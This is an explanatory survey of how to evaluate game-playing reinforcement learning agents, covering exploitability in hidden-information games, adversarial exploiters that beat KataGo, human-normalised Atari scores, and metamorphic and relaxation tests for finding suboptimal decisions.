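A tablebase can label a single chess move a mistake because both players see the whole board. In a game with hidden information, the value of a single bluff depends on how often the agent bluffs and how the opponent responds. Evaluators therefore test the whole policy by calculating how much the best possible opponent could win against it.

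Match results can't replace a test against the strongest possible opponent, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. For example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo, an open-source Go program that beats human professionals. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, but amateurs beat it easily.

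Ratings can hide such cycles. Elo predicts that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors players always choose rock, always paper and always scissors, and play each other equally often. Each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest between any two of them, although one side wins every time.

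### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. The table shows an opponent's average score for each move.

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
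| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response, or highest-scoring reply, is to play paper every time, against which the first player loses 0.25 a game. Mixing moves can't do better, since a mix scores an average of the three rows. Ordinary matches might never reveal this weakness, because the same player breaks even against constant rock and gains 0.25 a game against constant scissors.

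A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same expected result, called the value of the game. Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent wins beyond that value. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for an agent that plays policy π₁ as the first player and π₂ as the second:

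exploitability = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

J is the first player's expected return, and the second player's is −J. The maximum is the value of J when the best possible first player faces the agent, and the minimum is its value when the agent is the first player and faces the best possible second player.

Suppose a game is worth 0.4 to the first player. Against its best opponent, the agent earns only 0.3 when playing first and concedes 0.6 when playing second. Its exploitability is (0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.15, the average of its shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.2. The evaluator doesn't need to know the game's value, because it cancels out when the two shortfalls are added.

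If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, exploitability ranges from 0 to 1. In a game without draws, an exploitability of 0.2 means the best opponent would win 60% of games if the players took each role equally often.

### How self-play can go in circles

A rock-paper-scissors agent that repeatedly learns the best response to its own latest version will move from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, but the training record looks like steady progress because each version beats the previous one in every game.

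Policy-gradient methods change the policy more gradually, but Rudolph and colleagues note that these methods also generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play. A value-based agent that always takes its highest-rated action can't mix its moves, so it can never reach the equilibrium.

One remedy, fictitious play, trains each new policy against the average of all the earlier ones. In the example, the average over a full cycle plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, although no single version plays this way. The double oracle method finds an equilibrium mixture of the policies collected so far and trains a best response to it. Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, records how much better each action would have done in each situation and shifts the policy towards the actions that would have done better.

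These methods provably approach an equilibrium when the calculations are exact, but they are hard to adapt to neural networks. Fictitious play and double oracle also require solving a whole reinforcement learning problem every round to find a new best response.

A simpler approach keeps the policy from changing too sharply or becoming too predictable. In magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, each update chooses the policy that maximises

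expected action value − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy).

If the reference policy is random play, α sets how strongly the update favours variety. The number η sets how far the policy can move in one update. PPO similarly rewards varied play and limits the size of each update.

### Computing exploitability exactly

Once an evaluator freezes the agent's policy, they can treat the agent as part of the game's rules, so finding a best response is a single-player problem. A program can solve it by backward induction, but hidden information complicates the calculation because the opponent has to choose the same action in all the positions it can't tell apart.

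A small card game with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. The agent holds a high or a low card with equal probability. It always bets with the high card and bets half the time with the low one. When the agent bets, the opponent can fold and lose 1 chip, or call and either lose 2 chips to a high card or win 2 from a low one. Two-thirds of the agent's bets come from high cards, so the opponent's best response is to call, which loses an average of about 0.67 chips (⅔ × (−2) + ⅓ × 2), while folding loses 1.

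An opponent who could see the agent's card would fold against the high one and call against the low one, and so would break even. A program that solved the two positions separately would give the opponent this better result and overstate the agent's exploitability. To avoid this, the program has to evaluate the positions together, weighting each by its probability under the agent's policy.

Everything a player knows at a decision point, including the player's own earlier moves, is an information state. Leduc poker, a common test game, has only 936 of them. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs for five games with between 6 million and 27 million:

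- In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players can't see each other's marks, and learn that a square is taken only by trying it.
- Dark Hex applies the same rule to Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, here three cells by three.
- The "abrupt" version of each game takes away the player's turn for trying an occupied square.
- In Liar's Dice, each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret, and the players take turns making higher claims about all four until one challenges the other.

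Abrupt Dark Hex has more than 29 billion states even on a nine-cell board. To save memory, the researchers stored one number for each sequence of a player's own moves and observations, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. Finding best responses then took between 11 and 47 seconds. OpenSpiel, a standard library, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes available.

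### Comparing methods by exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to test whether games with hidden information need specialised learning methods. They compared three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, MMD and a PPO variant called PPG) with four specialised ones. The specialised methods were NFSP, which is based on fictitious play; PSRO, based on double oracle; ESCHER, based on CFR; and R-NaD, which was used to train DeepNash, the Stratego system that Ataraxos surpassed.

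For each method in each game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, then retrained the best five combinations with ten new seeds. They did 7,000 training runs in total, each 10 million steps long. None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close, while PSRO and ESCHER were mostly far behind.

General methods probably have a poor reputation partly because researchers used the wrong settings. The best results came with a reward for varied play of between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Such low values may suit a single-player game, where the best policy can be completely predictable, but they encourage predictable play that an opponent can exploit.

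The researchers acknowledge that their comparison has limits. Four of the five games are similar, they didn't test many variants of each specialised family, and longer training might change the ranking. They also expected the general methods to win, which could have influenced their choices, although they published every run and its settings.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, then tried to improve PPO itself. PPO evaluates an action partly by what happened afterwards, so players' later random choices add noise to the evaluation. In most single-player games, this noise fades as the agent settles on its preferred actions. But at an equilibrium in a game with hidden information, players usually have to keep randomising, so the noise remains.

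For example, in matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Against an opponent who chooses heads half the time, heads is as good as tails, but any single game makes it look like a gain or a loss of 1. Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, learns a value for each possible choice and averages over them, which here gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

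The table compares exploitability in two of the games. The figures for VRPO, MMD and MAPPO (a version of PPO whose value network sees hidden information during training) come from Fan and Farina, with the pull towards random play set to the strength that worked best for each method. The other figures come from Rudolph and colleagues. The two sources used different amounts of training, so only large differences between their figures are meaningful.

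| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| A form of CFR with exact tables | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| VRPO | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| MAPPO | 0.095 | 0.103 |
| MMD | 0.115 | 0.113 |
| Fictitious play with exact tables | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| PSRO, best tenth of settings | 0.750 or less | 0.796 or less |
| PSRO, median setting | 1 | 0.989 |

VRPO's exploitability in Abrupt Dark Hex means a perfect opponent would win about 54% of games against it. That is close to even, but the exact method's exploitability is over 80 times lower. The two rows for exact tables, both after 512 rounds, show that a proof of convergence doesn't guarantee fast progress.

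Fan and Farina report that VRPO's exploitability is more than 15% lower than that of the other methods under a shared training schedule. That schedule pulled every method towards random play at the strength that suited VRPO best, but most of the others did better with half that strength. When each method uses its own best strength, VRPO's exploitability is lower than the strongest rival's by 9% in Abrupt Dark Hex, 14% in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3% in Liar's Dice. The difference in Liar's Dice is too small to count, because VRPO scored 0.099 in one set of runs and 0.092 in another with the same settings, a wider gap than the one between 0.099 and the best rival's 0.102. Adjusting a different setting lowered VRPO's score there to 0.084, but nobody tuned both settings together for every method.

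### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Exact calculation is impossible in most games people play. When Fan and Farina moved on to two-player no-limit poker, they could only test VRPO by having it play a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. VRPO won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 19, but we can infer little from this about how a better-prepared opponent would do. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) provides ten games with hidden information and uses exploitability as the measure for only two, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. It scores the rest by chips won or win rate.

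The usual substitute is to freeze the agent's policy and train a second agent, the exploiter, to beat it. Whatever the exploiter wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much. Exploitability may be much higher than this bound. For example, an exploiter that tried only rock and scissors against the half-rock player would at best break even, although playing paper would win 0.25 a game.

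Ding's 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning* applies this test to the fighting game Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides. The agents came from five multi-agent training methods, plus one trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Against the best agent from each method, a PPO exploiter won between 88% and 100% of its rounds on average. The thesis uses this win rate as its measure of exploitability, so an unexploitable agent would score about 0.5 rather than 0. A win rate of 94% is an exploitability of about 0.88 on the earlier scale.

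League training greatly improved the agents' Elo ratings but hardly made them less vulnerable to exploiters. Among agents playing on the left, the best from league training, which keeps a population of rivals and dedicated exploiters, was rated 1,682, while the best from a simpler method was rated 1,080. With a gap that large, the higher-rated agent would be expected to beat the other about 97% of the time. Yet exploiters beat the league-trained agent in 94% of rounds and the other in 96%.

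People can act as exploiters too, as the Stratego champion did when he spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Ataraxos. In Street Fighter, players beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. But none of these agents was superhuman, and the built-in opponent beat most of them, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill.

### Beating KataGo

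KataGo, which learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero, is a better test of whether strong play prevents exploitation. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. During search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play it would have used its own network. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

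The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It led KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no points for the areas containing those stones. The researchers easily removed this weakness by stopping KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

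The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so an evaluator relying on those estimates would have missed the weakness.

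With more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost most of its games. Searching 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Searching 10 million, it lost 72% of 50 games. The margin of error on the 72% is about 13 percentage points, but losing even half its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat would be a serious weakness.

People could also learn this strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional should be almost certain to win. The trained adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had never played before.

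Trained exploiters have also beaten Go programs other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose exploiter beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with a search of 800 positions.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

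In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For the first of the other two, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence.

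| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
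| Vision transformer | ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. But each defence mainly protected against attacks the program had already met. The attackers' rings differed in size, position and contents, and a person who knows how to stop one can easily stop the others.

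The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the original type of network caused the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. An agent whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does may rarely reach a position that exposes a shared mistake. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using the method behind DeepNash, but had not tested either on Go.

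These experiments also show that an exploiter's failure is weak evidence that a program is safe. The ninth attacker won 42% of games even against a search of 65,536 positions, but an evaluator with only two other attackers might have concluded that the program was safe when it searched deeply. One of them, the separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions, won only 4% at 4,096 and stopped improving. The other, which had a different starting point, also failed against deeper search. Similarly, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions they trained against, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions.

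An evaluator should therefore train several exploiters from different starting points and report the most successful one, along with how much computation each used. It also helps to try the same procedure on an agent with a known weakness. If the procedure doesn't find that weakness, its failure to find one in a new agent is not evidence that the new agent has none.

Searching for difficult positions can be quicker than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly and needs no training itself. A weakness found this way may matter less if the situation never arises in normal play, so the evaluator should check whether an opponent could create it.

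### Safe play against weak opponents

A policy with zero exploitability is safe against every opponent in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it may win less than it could. Against the player who chooses rock half the time, the equilibrium policy breaks even, while constant paper gains 0.25 a game but has an exploitability of 1. A compromise is to play paper on 20% of turns and the equilibrium mixture on the rest, which gains 0.05 a game and risks losing 0.2. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt.

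Dark Hex gives a more extreme example. In the ordinary version on a 3 × 3 board, Rudolph and colleagues found a strategy that always wins for the first player, so the second player loses to best play whatever it does. An agent that uses this strategy when it moves first and plays at random when it moves second has an exploitability of zero. But when it moves second against a beginner who doesn't know the strategy, it would lose many games it could have won.

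Rudolph and colleagues point out that in complex games, policies with low exploitability usually beat ordinary opponents reliably, because those opponents make mistakes that lose them points. To find out how well an agent takes advantage of such mistakes, an evaluator has to measure its winnings against a range of weaker opponents and compare them with what a best response to each would earn.

The safety guarantee also doesn't hold in games with three or more players. Fan and Farina extend exploitability to such games by averaging how much each player could gain by changing policy alone. When this average is low, no single player can gain much by changing, but a player can still lose heavily if two others change their policies together.

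## Judging play in games that have not been solved

A single-player game such as Ms. Pac-Man has no opponent that an evaluator could train to exploit the agent, and it has too many states for backward induction. Nobody knows its optimal policy or what that policy would score. An evaluator can still compare the agent's score with other scores, search for mistakes in its play, and calculate limits on how much more any policy could score.

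### Scores relative to human play

Atari games score on very different scales, so researchers usually convert each result to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A value of 0 matches random play, and a value of 1, or 100%, matches a human reference score. For Ms. Pac-Man, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, list 242.6 points for random play and 6,951.6 for the human reference. One version of their agent, Rainbow-IQN, scored 9,901 after training on the experience of ten copies playing in parallel. Its human-normalised score is

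(9,901 − 242.6) / (6,951.6 − 242.6) = 1.44, or 144%.

The human reference for this score is modest, so the score does not by itself show superhuman play. The reference comes from the games tester in the 2015 study by Mnih and colleagues, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the score of a person given two hours of play. Blüml and colleagues call such scores "expert" because professional testers set them, while Toromanoff and colleagues call them a beginner's. Measured instead against the Ms. Pac-Man world record, which was 290,090 in July 2019, the same agent gets 3%.

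The table makes this comparison for three more agents, using the baselines that Toromanoff and colleagues list. Agent57's score comes from *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023). The scores of MuZero and DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

| Game | Agent | Score | Relative to the human reference | Relative to the world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
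| Ms. Pac-Man | Rainbow-IQN | 9,901 | 144% | 3% |
| Amidar | Agent57 | 29,660 | 1,727% | 28% |
| Breakout | MuZero | 799 | 2,750% | 92% |
| Assault | DreamerV3 | 26,010 | 5,611% | 308% |

Passing the human reference is weak evidence that an agent plays close to optimally. In Bank Heist, DreamerV3 scored 1,083 and MEME, the successor to Agent57, scored 87,793. Both beat the human reference of 753, but MEME's score is about 80 times DreamerV3's. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), MEME passed the reference in all 57 games within 390 million frames. But in the ten games from Alien to Berzerk, MEME beat the world record in only two and Agent57 in only three, according to the scores in *Learnable Behavior Control*.

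Averages over many games can hide this. DreamerV3's mean score relative to the records is 74%, but a few games like Assault account for much of it. When each game's score is capped at 100%, the mean falls to 38%. The human reference scores 13% on the same scale.

World records are a better standard than a tester's score, but they aren't optimal either. Agents have scored several times the world record in Assault, so that record was far below the best possible score.

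### Conditions that change a score

An agent can look much better or worse depending on the test conditions. Rainbow-IQN beat no world records when each game lasted at most five minutes, one with a limit of 30 minutes, and four with no limit. People set many of these records over several hours. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score depends mostly on the time limit.

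Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow, the agent they had built on, under stricter rules. They used sticky actions, gave the agent all 18 actions instead of only the useful ones, and didn't signal when it lost a life. Its median score relative to the records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is almost as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow under matching rules. The researchers changed all three conditions together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the randomness added by sticky actions.

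When a game has no randomness, even a world-record score can be a misleading measure of how well a system plays. The Ms. Pac-Man system reached 999,990 points, about 345% of the record, by replaying recorded moves on levels it had already practiced.

Training runs also differ by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several causes, including the network's random starting values, the agent's exploration and the order in which it learns from past experience. It calls a result from a single run "an anecdote". Toromanoff and colleagues had only one run for most games, because running every game once took about a year of computing on a single graphics processor. They did five runs on 14 games and found fairly small differences between the runs.

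*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposes ways to get more reliable conclusions from a few runs. One is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, if eight runs have human-normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 3 and 40, their ordinary mean is 5.8, almost entirely because of the score of 40. Their interquartile mean is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.4)/4 = 0.8.

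They also propose a way to calculate the margin of error. For each game, a program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats. It then calculates the overall score, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs per game, this range tends to be too narrow.

Researchers have widely adopted these methods. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the interquartile mean with a 95% interval best practice. Lintunen and Machado did five runs per game with a limit of 30 minutes of play, and reported the median, mean and interquartile mean with intervals. The human reference has changed much less, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the scores from 2015.

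Lintunen and Machado also report an "optimality gap", a statistic that Agarwal and colleagues introduced to measure the average shortfall from the human reference. Games above the reference count as having no shortfall, so an agent with scores of 0.4 and 5 in two games has a gap of (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. A gap of zero would mean only that the agent had reached the reference every time, not that its policy was optimal.

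### When the maximum score is known

Some games have a maximum score, which makes it easy to show that an agent is close to optimal. A player in Boxing can't score more than 100. MuZero and DreamerV3 both average 100 to the nearest point, so no policy could beat them by more than half a point. PPO averages 98, so it is at most about two and a half points short of optimal.

Breakout also has a maximum score. The Atari version has two walls, each with six rows of 18 bricks, and a brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row. Each wall is worth 18 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 7 + 7) = 432 points, so the maximum is 864, which matches the world record. MuZero's average score of 799 is therefore at most 65 points below optimal.

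These limits apply to the score, which may not be what the agent was trained to maximise. In Boxing, an agent that discounts rewards gets a higher return by winning quickly, so two agents that always score 100 can have different returns. In Bowling, where the maximum score is 300, Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent trained on clipped rewards learned to avoid strikes. Ten strikes in a row bring one large reward, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking down pins one by one brings many small rewards. This is partly why the agent scored far below 300.

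A limit on the score counter is not a maximum in this sense. When the score in Asterix reaches a million, it returns to zero, and the emulator reports this as a reward of −1,000,000. Toromanoff and colleagues' first version of Rainbow played almost perfectly, but its recorded scores varied between zero and a million. A weaker agent that never reached the limit could have had a higher average. The researchers found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommend checking for very large negative rewards.

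### Trying another action and playing on

The highest possible return is unknown in most games, but an evaluator can still show that a policy isn't optimal. The evaluator saves the game at one of the agent's decisions, forces a different action, and lets the agent play on from there. If the forced action reliably leads to a higher return than the agent's choice, the policy isn't optimal, because the agent could have taken that action itself. The test applies the Bellman condition to returns from actual play, so errors in the agent's value estimates don't affect it.

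In a game with randomness, the evaluator has to repeat both versions many times. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent turns left at a junction and then averages 2,150 points over 400 repetitions. When forced to turn right, it averages 2,400. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1,500 points, each average has a standard error of 1,500/√400 = 75, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 106. The 250-point lead is about 2.4 times that. Luck alone would give the right turn a lead that large about once in 110 comparisons.

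That would be fairly strong evidence if the evaluator had tested only this junction. But an evaluator who tries 300 alternative actions should expect about three leads this large even if none is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about this problem of making many comparisons. A simple solution is to repeat the most promising tests with new random events and use only the new results.

Changing one action may not reveal a mistake, as with the coin-taking policy in the three-room game. Forcing the policy to walk on once from the Gate lowers its return from 4 to 3.24, because it then comes straight back. Forcing it to walk on twice takes it to the chest and raises its return to 8.1.

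Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) used a version of the test that tries sequences of up to two actions in *Debugging a Policy*. They tested neural-network policies on planning problems, in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. In some of these problems every action can be undone, so any failure to reach the goal is avoidable. The test detected 97.8% of the avoidable failures in Transport, where trucks deliver packages, but only 19.8% in VisitAll, where a robot must visit a set of locations. A policy may still be far from optimal even if the test finds no better action.

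The test can also reveal mistakes that a match rate would miss. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of two neighbouring squares, each next to the goal. If there is no discounting and no penalty for moving, an agent can step back and forth between the squares forever while every move is correct by an exact solver's standard, like a chess program that keeps moving between won positions. Forcing the agent to step to the goal reveals the problem immediately.

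*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) tests changes to many decisions at once. The researchers' program, LEGIBLE, first finds rules that describe what an agent usually does, such as going north when there is a pellet to the north and no wall in the way. It then extends each rule to similar situations, such as a pellet to the east, and makes the agent follow the extended rule. A rise in the agent's average reward shows that the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in the others. The researchers found weaknesses this way in six versions of Pac-Man and five driving environments.

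This test works even if the situations aren't exactly alike. Their similarity only suggests which changes to try, and a higher reward shows that the original policy wasn't optimal.

### Using situations that are no harder

Another test compares how the agent does in two related situations. A relaxation is a changed version of a situation that is certain to be no harder than the original. If the agent does worse in the relaxed version, it must be making a mistake there. Writing s for the original situation and t for the relaxed one,

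v∗(t) ≥ v∗(s) ≥ v_π(s) > v_π(t).

The first step holds because t is no harder than s, the second because no policy beats the optimal one, and the third because the evaluator observed it. The agent's return from t is therefore below the best possible return from t. The evaluator doesn't need to know either optimal value. The test shows that the agent makes a mistake at some point after t, but it doesn't identify which decision was wrong.

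Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, tried this on three games. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method that compares a program's outputs for related inputs when nobody knows the correct output for either. The table shows the average number of avoidable failures found over eight rounds of testing.

| Game | Task | Change that makes it easier | Avoidable failures found |
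|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | drive to the end of a two-lane road without crashing | remove a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander | land a spacecraft on its legs on uneven ground | lower the ground | 59.1 |
| BipedalWalker | walk a two-legged robot over rough ground | smooth the ground | 13.3 |

These agents were fairly good; the one for LunarLander, for example, averaged 175 out of a possible 200 points. A program collected varied situations by taking random walks through each game and keeping those that differed enough from the ones it already had. When the agent started in one of these situations and failed, the program generated up to 500 slightly harder versions, for example by adding a car. If the agent succeeded in a harder version, its failure in the original was avoidable.

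Checking whether an agent's failures were avoidable is more informative than counting crashes. In LunarLander, a search showed that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, because the random walks had left the spacecraft in a position from which it could not recover. An evaluator who blamed the agent for every crash would have greatly overestimated its mistakes.

The counts in the table come from comparisons that used the same random events in both versions. This saves time but can count bad luck as a mistake. Suppose a driver changes lanes just before another car appears, and they crash. Staying put would have avoided the crash, but changing lanes may still have been the better choice given what the driver could know. Eniser and colleagues therefore also compared the chance of failure over 50 runs. In this slower comparison, 98% of the LunarLander failures from the faster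 test still counted as mistakes.

Highway is simple enough to work out exactly which failures were avoidable. The faster test found 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures, or 89%. The test based on 50 runs reported 553.2 situations in which the agent crashed more often than necessary, compared with 588.7 from the exact method. The second result is less certain because the program tries up to 500 harder versions with only 50 runs each, so one can appear safer by luck.

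Making a situation much easier reveals few of an agent's mistakes, because the agent will rarely do worse in the easier version. Eniser and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time by a small amount.

An agent may fail in an easier situation because it has never seen anything like it. This unfamiliarity matters less in a test of optimal play than in a test of which strategy the agent has learned, because an optimal policy for that situation would have succeeded. But if the situation can't arise in normal play, the mistake doesn't add to the agent's optimality gap from the normal start.

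### An extra life and a missing ghost

A change that looks helpful isn't always a relaxation, but giving a Ms. Pac-Man agent an extra life is one if the evaluator measures final score. The agent could play exactly as before until it would have run out of lives, then use the extra life to collect more points. If it averages 2,400 points from a position with two lives left and 2,100 from the same position with three, it is making a mistake when it has three.

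Removing a ghost also reduces the points available, though it seems to make the game easier. With four ghosts, the player can earn up to 3,000 points from ghosts per power pellet. With three, the maximum is 1,400, because the most valuable catch, worth 1,600, is no longer possible. Over the four power pellets in a maze, the maximum falls from 12,000 to 5,600. An agent whose score drops from 8,000 to 6,000 when a ghost is removed may be playing perfectly in both versions.

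Removing a ghost could still be a valid relaxation in a test of survival if the remaining ghosts move as they did before, because the player could follow the same route and meet no new danger. Whether a change counts as a relaxation therefore depends on what the evaluator is measuring.

Even the extra life is not a safe relaxation if the reward includes penalties. Sledge and Príncipe's agents lost 1 point for every move and 500 for touching a dangerous ghost. An extra life, which the agent can't decline, can then lead to more moves and another 500-point penalty. Before using a relaxation, the evaluator should be able to explain how any policy for the original situation could do at least as well in the changed one.

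That explanation is simple in Highway, where the same driving decisions work just as well with one fewer car. It is harder to give for the walking robot. Smoother ground is probably never harder to cross, but Eniser and colleagues rely on intuition for this.

### Finding relaxations automatically

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, had a program find the relaxations for planning problems. It divides a problem into parts, compares two situations part by part, and adds up the results. The total, D(s, t), is a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper t is to solve than s:

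D(s, t) ≤ (lowest cost from s) − (lowest cost from t)

If D is 2 and the policy solves s in 10 moves, t has a solution of at most 8 moves. If the policy also takes 10 moves from t, it wastes at least 2. The method also works when t may be harder than s. If D is −2, t has a solution of at most 10 + 2 = 12 moves, so a policy that takes 15 wastes at least 3.

The researchers first compared each test situation with up to ten slightly changed versions of it. They then developed an improved method that stores the best known solution for every situation the program has encountered. Whenever it finds a better one, it uses D to update the limits for related situations, which may reveal mistakes in situations it tested earlier. They also combined this method with standard search programs that look for better solutions directly.

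The table shows the share of test situations in which each method found a mistake. In Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms; in Satellite, satellites take pictures; in Storage, hoists move crates; and in Floortile, robots paint a floor. The first column gives results for the test by Steinmetz and colleagues that tries other actions and continues the game.

| Problem | Other actions | Changed situations | Shared limits and a short search | Shared limits and separate search programs |
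|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 45.6% | 11.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 48.9% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 28.9% | 10.8% | 25.5% | 32.6% |
| Floortile | 4.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

Simply comparing changed situations found the fewest mistakes in three of the four problems, partly because these policies run slowly and the researchers had time for only ten comparisons each. The combined method did best in all four. Across all nine problems in the study, trying other actions beat the combined method only in Blocksworld, where the agent restacks blocks. An evaluator who relied on one test could therefore miss most of the mistakes.

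These are planning problems with exact descriptions and no randomness. The method can't yet find relaxations for Ms. Pac-Man because an Atari game comes as a program, not as a list of actions and their effects. The researchers leave random events to future work.

### Newer testing tools

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, applied similar ideas to agents that carry out instructions in simulated homes. They make the task harder, or change it in a way that shouldn't matter, and check whether the agent finishes in fewer steps:

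- They make the agent head towards a different object first.
- They replace one of its actions with an irrelevant one, such as raising its arm, and let it continue.
- They ask for more, such as picking up a pillow instead of just finding it.
- They change the lighting or the material of the furniture.

In one case, an agent took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the researchers added another goal on the way, it needed only 113 steps to reach both, so its original route was at least 254 steps too long. Across four agents, an average of 31.9% of the tests revealed a wasteful plan. But an agent whose actions are partly random might do better on the harder task by luck, so an evaluator should repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

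*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides a free tool for running such tests on agents trained in standard game environments, including games with several agents. It lets an evaluator change the game at the start or at any step and records what happens. The evaluator still has to decide which comparisons are valid. For example, the researchers suggest doubling gravity for a landing spacecraft and checking that the agent uses more thrust. An agent that doesn't may well be making a mistake, but this is only an expectation about good play, whereas the argument for an extra life is a proof.

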